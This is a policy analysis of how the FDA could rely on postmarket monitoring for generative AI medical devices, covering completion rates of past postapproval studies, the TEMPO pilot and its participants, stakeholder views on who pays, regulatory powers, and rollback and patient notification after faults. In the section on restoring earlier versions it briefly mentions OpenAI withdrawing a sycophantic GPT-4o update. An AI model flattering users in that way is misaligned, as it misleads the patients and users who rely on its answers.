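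Regulators have often approved products on condition that the maker finishes a study later. *FDA Ordered Postmarket Studies to Better Understand Safety Issues* (US Government Accountability Office, 2015) covers 313 such studies of medical devices, which the FDA had ordered from 2007 to early 2015. It found that 20% were complete and 72% were still running. Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues (2015) followed 28 high-risk devices that the FDA had approved in 2010 and 2011, and found that makers had completed 6 of the 33 required studies. Some of the unfinished studies were long by design, so these figures don't show how many were late, but patients were using the devices in the meantime.

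Drug companies have a somewhat better record of completing studies after approval. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues examined 614 such studies that companies had taken on in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, the companies had completed just over half of the studies and had not started a fifth of them.

The closest precedent for accepting monitoring in place of fuller evidence before approval is accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients on early evidence while its maker runs a confirmatory trial. An FDA team (Beaver, Howie and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 93 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs over 25 years. Makers had confirmed a benefit in 55% of cases, 40% were still unresolved, and 5% had ended in withdrawal. Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim (2019) found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival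 in only 19 of the 93. Many of the other trials used indirect measures, such as tumour shrinkage, so how the regulator defined success mattered as much as whether the trial was finished.

The FDA can be slow to act even after a clear result. In 2011 it gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020. The maker contested the proposal, and the approval didn't end until April 2023. Devices can also stay on sale for years while their safety is in question. The FDA approved Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, in 2002 and ordered a new safety study in 2016 after thousands of complaints. Bayer stopped selling it in the United States at the end of 2018, citing poor sales, while that study was still under way.

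AI devices avoid one cause of these delays. A drug company may need years to recruit patients, whereas the medication tool produces enough replies for an audit within hours. Regulators would probably still be reluctant to withdraw a product, because doctors and patients come to depend on it and its maker will oppose its withdrawal. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before a drug receives accelerated approval, and simplified the procedure for withdrawal. A similar rule for AI would require the monitoring system to be running and to have produced its first results before wide release.

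### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already letting a few companies collect real-world data before authorisation, under the rules in its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. TEMPO is tied to ACCESS, a payment model in which Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions. While a device is in the pilot, the FDA can choose not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation. The maker can't offer the device for the same purpose outside ACCESS without authorisation.

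A device must support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision and must not pose a potential serious risk to patients. The FDA may ask an applicant for:

- data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed
- grounds for a reasonable expectation of benefit
- a plan for monitoring real-world performance
- performance goals and a statistical analysis plan
- interim reports, for example every six months, on harmful events and new risks

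Participants are expected to eventually use the data to seek authorisation. The agency plans to select up to about ten makers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; established heart, kidney and metabolic disease; chronic pain; and mental health.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists the participants as of 21 August 2026:

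| Company | Product | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Screening for diabetes and improving blood sugar control |
| Cadence Solutions | HypertensionOS | Helping clinicians adjust blood pressure medicines |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone |
| SonderMind | Smartphone app | Support for adults with moderate depression or anxiety |

Becker's counts the Cadence and Limbic products as generative. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* instead calls Cadence's product "algorithm-driven" and says Dexcom's includes generative AI insights.

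Limbic's product is probably the most informative test for generative AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes 20-minute therapy sessions in which an AI voice agent, overseen by clinicians, talks to patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety. Limbic will collect data on outcomes, safety and how patients use the service. According to Innolitics, Limbic has seven peer-reviewed papers, while the other three companies have published little about their study designs.

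The TEMPO pilot has no results to judge yet. The FDA selected the first participant, Dexcom, on 22 July 2026, so its first six-monthly report would not be due until about January 2027. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their intended uses in the pilot.

TEMPO may also be a weak test of whether monitoring can replace evidence before approval. The published rules call for performance goals but don't require a comparison group, and many people with depression improve without treatment, especially if they seek help when they feel worst. If half of Limbic's patients recovered, the company might meet its goal without anyone knowing how many would have recovered anyway. Good results from supervised devices would also be weak evidence about an autonomous one. But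 the pilot could show whether companies deliver their reports on time and how the FDA responds when a report shows poor results. That evidence would be useful because these are the weakest parts of the argument for relying on monitoring.

### Who should monitor, and who should pay

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's discussion paper makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, although clinicians, hospitals and insurers may have a role. The industry has resisted broad new duties. In January 2025, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that the FDA already had sufficient powers before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its regulatory pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

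The comments on the FDA's September 2025 request were split in a similar way. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, and medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it. Device companies and their lobbying groups preferred existing quality systems and a risk-based approach over universal monitoring requirements. Their position is weak because the existing quality rules don't require a new check when performance drifts without a design change. Lenz thinks the rules may need updating.

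Healthcare providers submitted many of the more than 500 comments on the 2026 paper. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies held responsible because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that ATA Action, a telehealth group, also asked for manufacturer accountability, along with change control plans and joint federal and state sandboxes where companies can try out products under relaxed rules.

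Providers are right that only the maker has the complete logs and knows when the prompt changed. But the maker usually can't see that a patient fainted two days after reading a reply. It would be sensible for the maker to pay for audits and keep the records, and for hospitals to report harm and give auditors access to outcomes. Hospitals have limited capacity even for this, as the American Hospital Association has told the FDA. But the association also sees gaps in how the agency's existing pathways handle monitoring.

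The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants requirements, including controls after sale, to rise gradually with risk. It warns that sharp jumps in requirements between risk categories would encourage makers to design around the boundaries. It also objects to treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default, arguing that a tool that prepares a patient for an appointment differs from one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The distinction is fair, but patients are less likely than clinicians to notice a wrong answer. The Chamber's members include device makers, foundation model suppliers and health systems, all of which have a financial interest in having someone else pay for monitoring.

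Patient advocates' support for more monitoring doesn't mean they would accept weaker tests before sale. At the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting, Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen asked for strong monitoring, representative training data, and disclosure whenever a product uses generative AI, according to the agency's summary. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that oversight should extend to chatbots and AI companions even if their makers don't market them for health.

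Trading premarket evidence for monitoring would also change when companies pay. Innolitics presents this as an advantage, because evidence would become a running expense instead of an investment before launch. But a start-up that can't afford a premarket study may also struggle to pay for years of audits, and if the company fails, there may be nobody left to monitor its product. A regulator could require the maker to set aside money in advance for monitoring and an orderly shutdown.

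### Which powers the FDA has

The FDA has several ways to require monitoring. It can make a study a condition of approval for a high-risk device. It can also set special controls for a new type of device that goes through the De Novo route, and later devices of the same type must meet them too. RAPS reports that a speaker at the 2024 advisory meeting suggested the De Novo route for generative devices.

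Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets the FDA order a maker to collect data on certain devices already on the market. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, favours targeted checks on AI devices whose outputs give objective grounds for concern. An order under Section 522 generally can't require more than 36 months of surveillance without the maker's agreement, so it suits a single investigation better than permanent supervision. A tool whose supplier replaces the foundation model twice a year needs monitoring for as long as people use it.

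The powers to stop a product are harder to use. Most recalls are voluntary. The FDA can order one if there is a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, and it can suspend the approval of a high-risk device on similar grounds. The law has no equally clear provision for suspending a 510(k) clearance.

These powers mostly depend on evidence of harm, so they are poorly suited to enforcing a promise of monitoring made in return for weaker evidence before approval. Suppose the medication tool's maker promises 1,590 reviews but completes only 50 and finds one serious error. Fifty reviews would be too few to demonstrate reliability or justify an alarm. If the agency had accepted weak evidence before launch, it would still have weak evidence and little basis for a recall. It could act against the maker for breaking a binding monitoring requirement, but the product might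 stay on sale during the dispute. An authorisation that lapsed unless the maker demonstrated reliability by a fixed date would solve this, though it would probably need a new law for devices on the 510(k) route.

From 2017, the FDA worked with nine companies, including Apple and Roche, on Pre-Cert, a pilot that explored lighter premarket review for software makers with good development practices and strong monitoring. In 2022 the agency concluded that this approach would require legislation. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) casts doubt on whether the FDA can legally let some devices onto the market without authorisation under its TEMPO pilot while requiring authorisation for similar devices outside it. Covington expects that formal policy on generative devices could take months or years.

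### What should happen after an alarm

The maker can usually act fastest, because it can switch off a dangerous function for every user at once. A hospital can stop its own staff from using a tool, but it can't protect patients who use the tool at home. The FDA is the slowest of the three, and its main role is to make sure the maker doesn't ignore an alarm. The authorisation should therefore state who must act, at what threshold and by when. For the medication tool, it might require the maker to stop answering dose questions within a day of a confirmed breach and refer patients to a pharmacist. This would keep the rest of the tool available, which matters for patients who have no other quick source of advice.

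Restoring an earlier version is often the quickest repair, as it was when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. US rules shouldn't prevent this, because FDA guidance on software changes generally lets a maker document a change that only returns a device to its last cleared specification, instead of filing a new submission. The practical obstacles are greater, because the maker must have kept the old prompts, documents and guardrails as well as the model, and the supplier must still offer that model. The old version may also have faults. If release 4.2 corrected a dangerous dose and release 4.3 introduced a different error, going back to 4.1 would bring back the dangerous dose. The maker should therefore run the safety tests on the restored version before it reaches patients, and rehearse the procedure before an emergency.

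Restoring the software doesn't help patients who have already followed bad advice. If a fault raises the medication tool's serious error rate by one percentage point for two weeks, about 4,700 more of its 467,000 replies in that time will contain a serious error. A warning to every user would alarm about a hundred times as many people as necessary, and many might ignore it. If the fault affected only questions about warfarin, the maker could search its logs for those questions and start by contacting the patients who asked them, provided it had kept the logs and had a way to reach the patients.

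When a maker corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, US rules generally require it to tell the FDA within ten working days. The FDA can also order a maker to notify patients if a device poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, but a modest rise in wrong answers might not meet that standard.

Patients also need information before anything goes wrong, especially if a regulator has accepted more uncertainty on their behalf. Healthcare organisations that use a TEMPO device must get enhanced consent from patients and explain the device's place in the pilot, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. For the medication tool, a similar notice could list the missing evidence, when it is due, and how the maker will contact patients if the results are bad.
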